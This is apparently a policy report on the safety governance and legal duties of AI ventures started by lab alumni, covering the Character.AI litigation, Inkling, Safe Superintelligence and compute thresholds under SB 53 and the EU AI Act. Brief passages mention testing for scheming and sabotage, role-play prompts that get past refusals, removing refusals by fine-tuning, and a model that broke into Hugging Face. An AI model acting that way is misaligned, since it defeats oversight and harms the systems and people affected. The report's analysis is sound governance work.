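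*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a US Senate committee, includes Shazeer's court filings as attachments. In a sworn declaration, Shazeer said he saw a chance to advance the industry and denied founding the company to develop dangerous technology. His lawyers added that Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" the decision. Shazeer said the new model built on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's secrets, code or data. For more than a year, the company got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle. He said he first considered returning to Google in about November 2023 and also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

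Shazeer had an obvious interest in saying all this, though he said it under penalty of perjury. But the complaint quotes an interview in which he said he could not "do anything fun" with language models at Google and wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a researcher who wants to ship a product will be frustrated by whatever prevents it, and may leave without giving much thought to the safety rules themselves. Whatever the researcher's motive, the product reaches the public without the review that had held it back.

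Google's reasons may also have been mixed. Garcia's own lawyers alleged that it feared for its brand and was unwilling to take the risk "under its own name". In 2023 Google released its own chatbot, Bard, which the lawyers say used technology from the same line of work. If the founders had stayed, Google might have released something similar a year or two later. The move clearly changed who decided when the technology was ready and for which users.

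Shazeer's lawyers also argued that even if the founders had set up the company "to bypass another company's safety protocols", that would not be the kind of improper conduct that lets a Florida court look past a company to its owner. The argument concerned one narrow doctrine, but it matters for every departure in this report because leaving a company's rules behind without breaking any law is not obviously a wrong that anyone can sue over.

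### What Garcia claimed against Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders, Google and its parent, Alphabet. She alleged that the app was defective, that the defendants had failed to warn families of its dangers, and that its characters deceived users by insisting they were real people.

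Garcia's son died more than five months before the licence deal, so the deal could not have contributed to his death. To hold Google responsible, Garcia had to show that it was involved before the deal. In Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025), a Google spokesperson said that the two companies were "completely separate" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. Garcia's lawyers replied that Google had been "instrumental" in the design.

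They had two main theories. One was that Google was the maker of a component, like a firm that supplies a faulty part for someone else's car. The other was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI by helping it while knowing the product was defective.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

Google and the other defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case continue, including both theories against Google.

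On the component theory, Conway held that it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. A lab does not become liable for a startup merely by publishing research that the startup's founders use. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's chips. If true, these allegations could make Google a supplier that took a substantial part in building the product.

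Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, including the worry that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. To show substantial help, she pointed to Google's cloud services. Selling a routine service to a wrongdoer does not count as substantial help, but Conway accepted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's specific needs.

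Conway came closest to ruling on the licence itself when she considered Garcia's claim that Google had unfairly profited from Sewell's data. Garcia argued in part that Google had gained access to models trained on what users typed, but Conway rejected this argument because Florida law requires a more direct benefit. The claim survived only because Garcia also alleged that Google had received user data directly. So although Conway let most of the case proceed, she did not accept that licensing a model made Google answerable to the people whose conversations had trained it.

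Conway dismissed one claim entirely, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and dropped Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than from the ideas it expressed.

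The founders argued separately that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived in California and had no relevant ties to Florida. Garcia replied that they had controlled Character.AI so fully that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence on this, after which the founders could raise their objection again.

This reasoning could affect other labs that help former employees. Google, for example, is an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner. Under Conway's approach, those links alone would not make Google liable for what Discovery Loop builds. The risk of liability would grow if Google supplied tailored help after its own researchers had documented a danger in the same technology. This gives labs a reason to ask about safety before they help, but it also gives less careful labs a reason not to record their concerns.

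The inference that Google knew about the defect was probably the weakest step in the reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway could not yet consider what Google had done to fix the problems after 2021, or how Character.AI had changed the technology. Google might have believed that the problems had been dealt with. Knowing about flaws in LaMDA is also different from knowing about flaws in an app that another company released a year later.

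That July, Garcia added detail to the aiding-and-abetting claims, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Google told Law360 after the ruling that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

### What the settlement leaves open

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to a filing quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases.

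The court dismissed Garcia's case after the parties agreed in principle to settle, but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In late February, Law360's chronology of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, still described the settlement as pending while lawyers argued over fees.

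In the May 2025 ruling, one federal trial judge thought a lab could, in principle, be liable for a product that its former employees built elsewhere. Lawyers in other cases can cite the ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it. Conway assumed the facts and tested only the law, so the ruling does not establish that Google supplied a component, knew of a defect or caused a death. A jury might have found Shazeer's account true.

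The settlement did not reveal those facts. Defendants sometimes settle weak cases to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial, so paying is not proof of fault. Nobody can work out each defendant's share of the blame from a joint settlement without knowing who paid what. The founders' argument that the court had no power over them was still in dispute in December 2025, a month before the deal.

The lawsuit did make people explain themselves, though. Shazeer's lawyers handed over about 430 documents, and Garcia's lawyers questioned him under oath. The court was a forum in Bovens's sense, so the founders did not entirely escape accountability. But much of what the court obtained stayed out of public view. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets.

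In this case, the gap in accountability came before anyone was harmed. At Google, reviewers outside the team could stop a release, and according to press accounts they did. Shazeer described a Character.AI board that met regularly and that an investor joined in 2023. He discussed payroll, funding and company records, but did not say whether directors ever questioned the product's safety. A lawsuit requires an injured person who can trace the harm to a company that can pay. Lawsuits may be enough to discipline a chatbot maker, but they are a poor substitute for review before release when a model could help someone build a weapon.

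### Why competition reviews do not settle the question

Competition authorities have examined licence-and-hire deals more closely than any other public bodies. Garcia's lawyers alleged that companies use these deals to avoid those authorities' scrutiny, since a company that hires a team and buys a licence has not formally bought another company.

That did not work on the CMA. British law lets it review a merger when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise means business activities, whatever legal entity carries them out. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". It said that Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign, that no offer depended on the others, and that Inflection still controlled its own products. The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how and existing projects, which could continue Inflection's consumer work immediately,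 and that Microsoft could not have assembled such a team by hiring people one at a time. It added that a team with the relevant know-how might count as an enterprise even without a licence.

The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly without people to develop it, so the team is the core of the business. The same reasoning is useful for safety, where someone tracing a risky project should follow the people who can continue it, even if the company that started it still owns the code.

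The CMA nonetheless cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, seven weeks after opening its formal inquiry (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Losing Inflection as a competitor would not hurt customers much, because Pi had few British users, had struggled to gain more, and had features that rivals could easily copy. Given the same facts, a safety regulator might have had other worries, such as whether a company that had lost nearly all its staff could still look after a chatbot that people confided in.

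The difference comes from the legal test, which required the CMA to ask whether the deal might substantially lessen competition. In its background discussion, the CMA included safety among several ways to compare models, alongside response time and ease of use. Under this test, a small startup with a dangerous model could pass more easily than a large one with excellent safeguards.

For investments, the CMA has instead asked whether a large company can influence a smaller one's policy. That question is closer to what someone judging a new venture needs to know. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA found Google had no such "material influence" over Anthropic's commercial policy, partly because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. But the CMA was looking for influence over commercial decisions, so its finding does not show whether Google could question Anthropic's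 safety decisions.

In the United States, the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* cites press reports from mid-2024 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and was looking into a similar one between Amazon and the startup Adept. Those reports don't show how either inquiry ended, so anyone relying on them in 2026 should check the outcomes and whether the FTC imposed any conditions. Even if it did, the conditions would normally aim to restore competition, for instance by making a company license its technology to more rivals, which could give more companies access to a dangerous model.

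## Checking what safety governance the new venture has

A competition authority can clear a deal without asking who will test the next model or who could stop its training. Finding that out about a new venture means reading what it has published and asking it about the rest. Seven questions cover most of what matters, starting with what the company does to its models and ending with whether anyone could enforce its commitments.

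### Seven questions, in order

1. Has the company published a safety policy with thresholds? Look for the policy itself, because a page of principles can look much the same at a glance. To tell them apart, try to describe a test result that would force the company to delay a release. If you can't, there is no threshold.

2. Does it test models before release, and before its own staff put them to work? The answer should be in the model card, a summary that developers publish with a model, and in the part of the policy that sets its scope. A thorough card for a released model tells you nothing about a stronger one that the company has used in-house for a year. Low scores also mean little if the testers made no serious effort to draw the capability out.

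3. Who outside the company has tested its models? The testers' own reports are the best evidence, and the company's summary of them is second best. A respected tester's name shows that the tester had some access. It doesn't show that they had enough time, saw the final version or were free to publish bad news.

4. How does it protect its weights from theft? A security standard in the policy would answer this, as would an outside auditor's report. A general security certificate can mislead, because it may cover customer data and leave out the weights.

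5. Which named person or body can stop the work? Look in the policy, the company's charter or the board's terms of reference. At a startup the named person may be a founder, who would be stopping their own project. If the chief executive can overrule a safety officer, that officer can only advise.

6. How can staff raise a concern? Read the whistleblowing policy together with the standard employment contract, which may forbid what the policy encourages. Anonymous reporting offers little protection in a company of 50 people, where colleagues can guess who wrote a complaint.

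7. What has to happen before the company changes its policy? Look for an amendment procedure, a log of changes and copies of old versions. A company can follow its procedure perfectly and still weaken the policy, so compare the texts themselves.

It helps to save a dated copy of each document, because companies often rewrite these pages and it's hard to hold anyone to a promise once the only copy is gone.

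### How the large labs do on the same questions

The lab its founders left is a fairer benchmark for a startup's safety governance than an ideal. Almost any startup will fall well short of an ideal, and the lab may too.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic lacked safeguards that some other company had already promised.

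The labs scored especially low on who has the authority to stop work. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, though Anthropic got 75% and three other labs got 25%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. In most of the policies, phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" also weaken the biggest promises, including any promise to pause development.

The standard is demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to work out their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their actual practices. Still, a startup with no policy would score zero, only 18 points below the median company that has one.

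The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. In July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades reflect more than governance, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

 

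The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its internal safety group.

The labs' promises also change. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development while it has a significant lead. The argument may be right, but any company can make it about its rivals, and companies will be most tempted to do so when competition is fiercest. According to the index's experts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges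 to pause alone.

Anthropic's pledge was stricter in January 2026 than in March, so the right version to compare a new venture with depends on the question. Comparing the venture with the version in force on the day the founders left shows what their departure changed. Whether they would face more scrutiny if they had stayed depends on the current version.

### Thinking Machines and its Inkling models

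Thinking Machines, whose founding group came from OpenAI, is easier to check than most new ventures because it has released models. On July 15, 2026, it published Inkling, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed.

The company describes its safety work in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post on its website. Its staff ran three sets of internal tests:

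- The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with hacking. Staff tested what the models know and whether they can put that knowledge to use in realistic settings.
- A broader set covered direct requests for harmful content and misbehaviour when a model acts as an agent with tools.
- The last paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

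Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage work or notice that someone was testing it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Thinking Machines' most useful test addressed this problem. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models gave no more help than existing open-weight models did. A determined attacker might also train a model on specialist biology material, which is a harder test than removing refusals.

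This is a serious programme for a company of about 100 people, and the company can answer the questions about release tests and outside testers better than many larger ones could. But outsiders can check very little of it. The only safety figures in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) come from tests of how the model responds to harmful and harmless requests. On one of them, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78% against adversarial prompts, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for Claude Fable 5. These figures measure refusals, which the company itself says cannot be a lasting safeguard once the weights are public. The model card gives no scores for weapons, hacking or loss of control, where the danger would be greatest.

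In *Inkling*, the developer Willison (2026) called the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs." A short card could still be good if it included the right numbers. Thinking Machines also sums up the findings of all four outside testers in one sentence, so readers can't tell whether any had reservations.

The company acknowledges in the card that Inkling sometimes complies when a user disguises a harmful request as role-play. It sensibly advises developers to add their own filters, but a developer who wants the harmful answers will ignore that advice.

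Thinking Machines discloses less on the other questions. In the post and the card, it does not name anyone who can stop a release, describe a channel for staff concerns, explain how it protects weights before publishing them, or set a rule for testing models that only its own staff use. It may have all of these. The outside testers could question the company about Inkling, but neither document gives them the power to stop a release.

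### Why "no worse than what is out there" is a weak standard

Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling because it concluded that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. The company considered the model's raw capability, and also whether its handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

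There is a good case for this approach. A criminal who can already download a comparable model gains little from another one, so withholding Inkling would have done little to prevent an attack. It would also have kept the model from researchers and people who defend computer systems.

This rule becomes a problem when many developers follow it. Suppose the most capable open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of help with cyberattacks, and every developer treats a rise of less than 5 points as immaterial. Five developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last. The best open model now scores 60. Every release met the standard, and nobody had to decide whether 60 was too high. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that large labs could weaken standards across the industry by measuring risk against their competitors.

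The rule also lets the least careful developer set the acceptable level of risk. If a company releases a dangerous model, everyone else can match it and still claim to have added no risk. Nobody can recall open weights, so if someone later finds a better way to draw out a dangerous skill, Inkling and the models Thinking Machines compared it with will still be available. The comparison might still hold, but the risk would be higher than anyone thought in July.

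A fixed limit would deal with most of this. The company would set a level of help with a weapon or a cyberattack at which it will not release a model, whatever others have done, and use the comparison only below that level. When Thinking Machines' founders left OpenAI in late 2024, OpenAI still had such a limit, a ban on releasing models above "medium" risk, which it loosened the following April. So the founders now work under a weaker standard than the one they left, but perhaps not one much weaker than OpenAI's current one.

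Thinking Machines calls the post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and plans to publish a fuller standard, with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. Inkling is well behind the frontier, so a stop condition might not have changed this release. But the company would do better to write the conditions before it trains a model that might meet them. Once it has spent heavily on a model, it will have a strong reason to set conditions that the model narrowly avoids meeting.

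The company proposes to release future models in stages. A few vetted users would get access through its servers first, then the public would, and the company would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. Until it releases the weights, it can watch for misuse and cut people off. Inkling's weights, by contrast, were available from the start. Willison reported that the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. That testing may have been about performance as well as safety.

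Thinking Machines is also interested in leaving dangerous documents out of the training data, a safeguard that might survive fine-tuning. Early studies suggest this lowers a model's scores on weapons tests without harming its other abilities. A capable model might still work out what the developers removed, and the company describes this as an open research question.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about how it practises safety, despite its name. Ilya Sutskever founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Gross left for Meta a year later, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever became chief executive.

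FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds for Safe Superintelligence, totaling $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Both totals rest on press reports, because Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence did not disclose the size of the latest investment when Nvidia announced it (NVIDIA, 2026). The company has about 50 staff. When it raised money in 2025, it had no revenue and no product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

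Safe Superintelligence's public safety commitment fits in a paragraph. Its website said that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead," and that its business model protects safety and security from short-term commercial pressure. These are worthwhile aims, but the company gives no way to measure whether safety is ahead, so even its own staff might disagree about whether it had broken the promise.

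The claim about commercial pressure is also hard to assess. A company with billions in the bank and no customers can wait to release a product. But Globes reported in August, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards one.

The company's best-known plan was to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products along the way. Sutskever softened this in a podcast interview in November 2025, saying, according to Marketing AI Institute, that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan." A gradual release could be safer, because outsiders would see problems while the models were still fairly weak. But he made this substantial change in an interview, which shows why the question about changing a policy matters. With no written policy or amendment procedure, nobody could tell whether the company had changed its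 commitment or Sutskever, its chief executive, had only changed his own view.

In August 2026, several people hinted that Safe Superintelligence would soon release its first model. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to do so that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in the company, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. According to FutureSearch, the company had not released a model by November 25. FutureSearch's timeline has at least one error, dating the November 2025 interview to July 2026, but a public release would be hard to miss.

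If a model does arrive, the usual tests before release may not be enough. Sutskever expects it to keep learning after release, according to a summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*. Developers normally test a finished model and assume that people will use that same model. A model that keeps learning could pass every test in March and behave differently in June. An expert quoted by Globes said that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. A policy for such a model would have to specify how often the company repeats its tests and what it does if the results change.

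### Nothing published and nothing in place

Safe Superintelligence has not publicly answered most of the seven questions, but it may still have safeguards. It keeps its research private and may do the same with its safety procedures. In a company of 50 people, Sutskever could also stop a training run by telling the staff in person, without a formal procedure.

How much you can infer from a company's silence depends on how likely it would be to speak if it had something to report. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a venture has a real procedure for stopping dangerous work. If companies with such a procedure publish it 60% of the time, finding nothing should lower your estimate to about 29%. If the company is so secretive that it would publish only 5% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but Thinking Machines is closer to the first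 case, because it writes openly about its testing, and Safe Superintelligence is closer to the second.

A company with no published safety framework may still have safety measures in place. The *AI Safety Index* credits Z.ai, a Chinese developer without a published framework, with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models in internal use. The reviewers may have learned of these from Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey. Z.ai scored higher overall than xAI, which had published a framework, but the institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, so the comparison is little evidence of the company's own initiative. It is just as easy to overestimate a company's safeguards because it has a detailed policy. OpenAI had a long and detailed one when one of its models broke into Hugging Face, but it had not been monitoring that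 model.

For each question, a careful record should distinguish four cases: the company has published an answer, has answered privately, has declined to answer, or has not been asked. The last two look identical on a website, so it helps to send the company the questions in writing and note the date. Outside testers and former employees may be able to supply some of the missing information, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

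Safeguards that a company keeps private can make it safer without making it accountable to anyone. An investor who can see the safety policy and has a right to act on it could hold the company accountable. Nvidia had what it called "rare access" to Safe Superintelligence's research before investing, but the companies did not say whether that included safety procedures, or whether Nvidia can ask to see them now that it has invested.

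### A cheap place to start

A small company may not be able to afford a large lab's safety department. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies in this position, with blanks for them to fill in. METR offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation.

The draft begins with three conditions that must all hold for the company to treat a model as safe to develop and release, at least with regard to catastrophe. The model must score below set marks on general tests, such as mathematics and programming. It must also score well below human experts and leading models on inexpensive tests of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

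If any condition fails, stricter rules take effect at once. The company tests properly for dangerous capabilities and sends a report to an internal committee and an outside organisation, which decide together what the tests have ruled out. The company may not train the model further than both have approved. It repeats this process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested.

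The draft covers all seven questions. The company names one person with primary responsibility, lets staff report breaches anonymously and hires an outside organisation to check its compliance every year. A committee must approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes it with a log of earlier changes. The strict rules also set security requirements for model weights.

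It would suit a venture that does research for years without releasing anything, because the tests run during development. A company whose model can automate AI research must publish a plan for keeping the model under control before staff use it, and write a structured argument that the model will not cause unacceptable harm. Discovery Loop, with its thousands of automated improvement loops, could adopt that rule now.

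But the example scores are out of date. They come from 2024 models, the best of which scored 42.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Inkling, which its makers say is not at the frontier, scores 43.9% on a revised version of that test. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but if a company kept the old scores as its thresholds, any serious new model would probably fall under the strict rules immediately. METR warns that those rules may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

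A company could avoid the strict rules by raising the marks every year as the frontier advances, and the draft allows this if the committee approves. That would bring back the problem with Thinking Machines' standard, because the company's model would only have to be behind everyone else's to avoid the strict rules. Keeping the marks fixed would cost a well-funded venture more in testing, but a company that can raise a billion dollars can afford it.

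## Working out which laws apply to the new venture

METR's draft policy binds only companies that choose to adopt it. A venture that adopts no such policy may still have legal duties, because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. A bill in Congress would replace much of what the three states require. Where a company's founders used to work makes no difference under any of these laws or the bill.

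A new venture's legal duties depend on how much computing power it has used to train a model, how much money it makes or spends, who controls it, and whether it has done anything yet that triggers them. Checking in that order saves time because a company below the computing threshold can usually skip the remaining checks.

### Which laws are in force

In the United States, only California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is in force. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date still listed in November in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026).

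Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that some duties, including a yearly outside audit, start a year later.

The EU AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission can fine them from August 2026.

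The FRONTIER Act is only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in September, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If it passed, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets.

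| Law | Compute line | Money test for the heavier tier | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for the heavier duties | None | In force |
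| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Bill in a House committee |

### Training compute

The three state laws share SB 53's definition of a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A venture that builds only a protein-design model would therefore probably have no obligations under SB 53, however much computing power it used.

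A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. Some duties can therefore start while the model is still in training. The computing total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

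A well-funded startup could afford to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. As a rough estimate, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Discovery Loop raised more than eight times that in its first round. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California.

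The EU's main line is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. It must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
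- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold belongs in the same class because of its capabilities. None of the American laws lets a regulator add models this way, so a venture with an unusually efficient and dangerous model could stay outside all of them.

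In the EU, providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Unless the model is open-source, they must also keep technical documentation.

Many ventures will start from someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, are less clear, but they probably don't treat a startup that lightly adapts a downloaded frontier model as a frontier developer. Although the total they count includes the original training run, they define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup didn't do that run.

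### Estimating the compute behind Inkling

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute from other figures. Thinking Machines Lab has published the two figures needed for Inkling, its open-weight model. It reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token (a word, part of a word, or a small piece of an image or sound). The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens before the later stages of training.

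A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. Running the model forward takes about two, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes about four. That gives:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This estimate is about 11% above the EU line and about a ninth of the American one.

Later training could change the total. Raschka, in *Inkling Architecture Benchmark Notes*, reports that most of this training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million recorded attempts at tasks. Each token in those attempts took about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. The length of the attempts is unknown, so the table below shows results for several assumed lengths.

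| Assumption about later training | Estimated total | Share of the American line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 30 million attempts averaging 20,000 tokens | 1.13 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 30 million attempts of 1 million tokens, the longest text Inkling can handle | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Eight times as much computing as the first stage | 9.96 × 10^25 | Just under 100% |

The third row leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require, so the true figure for that case would be higher. Even so, it seems very unlikely that training Inkling took 10^26 operations. The model almost certainly doesn't create any obligations for Thinking Machines under SB 53, although the company would have some if it were already training a large enough successor.

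The EU result is less certain. If only 37 billion of the 41 billion active parameters did the full six operations, the first stage would fall just short of 10^25. Developers sometimes don't count the parameters that only look up each token, which could explain part of such a difference. Later training adds to the total, and so does the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which the AI Act's preamble includes but the American definitions don't mention. Thinking Machines Lab used such data for both text and images, according to its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). Inkling is therefore probably above the EU threshold, but a careful lawyer would want the company's own figures.

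According to the same summary, Inkling entered the EU market on July 15, 2026, the day of its release, and Thinking Machines has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The company must still comply and show the Commission by other means how it does so. It has named a representative in the EU, which the Act requires of foreign providers except for open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold. The company may have done this because it thinks Inkling is above the threshold, or because its lawyers are cautious. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, where readers can check whether Inkling appears.

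Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters. If the company trained it on the same number of tokens, its training compute would be about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU line. A startup that adapted the larger Inkling would become a provider under the one-third rule only if it used about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the model on another 15 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning needs far fewer.

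### Revenue and spending

Once a company has passed the American compute line, its revenue decides how much it owes. SB 53 gives every frontier developer three main duties, apart from those concerning whistleblowers:

- When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with a way to contact the company, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.
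- It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

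A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and rules for internal use. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

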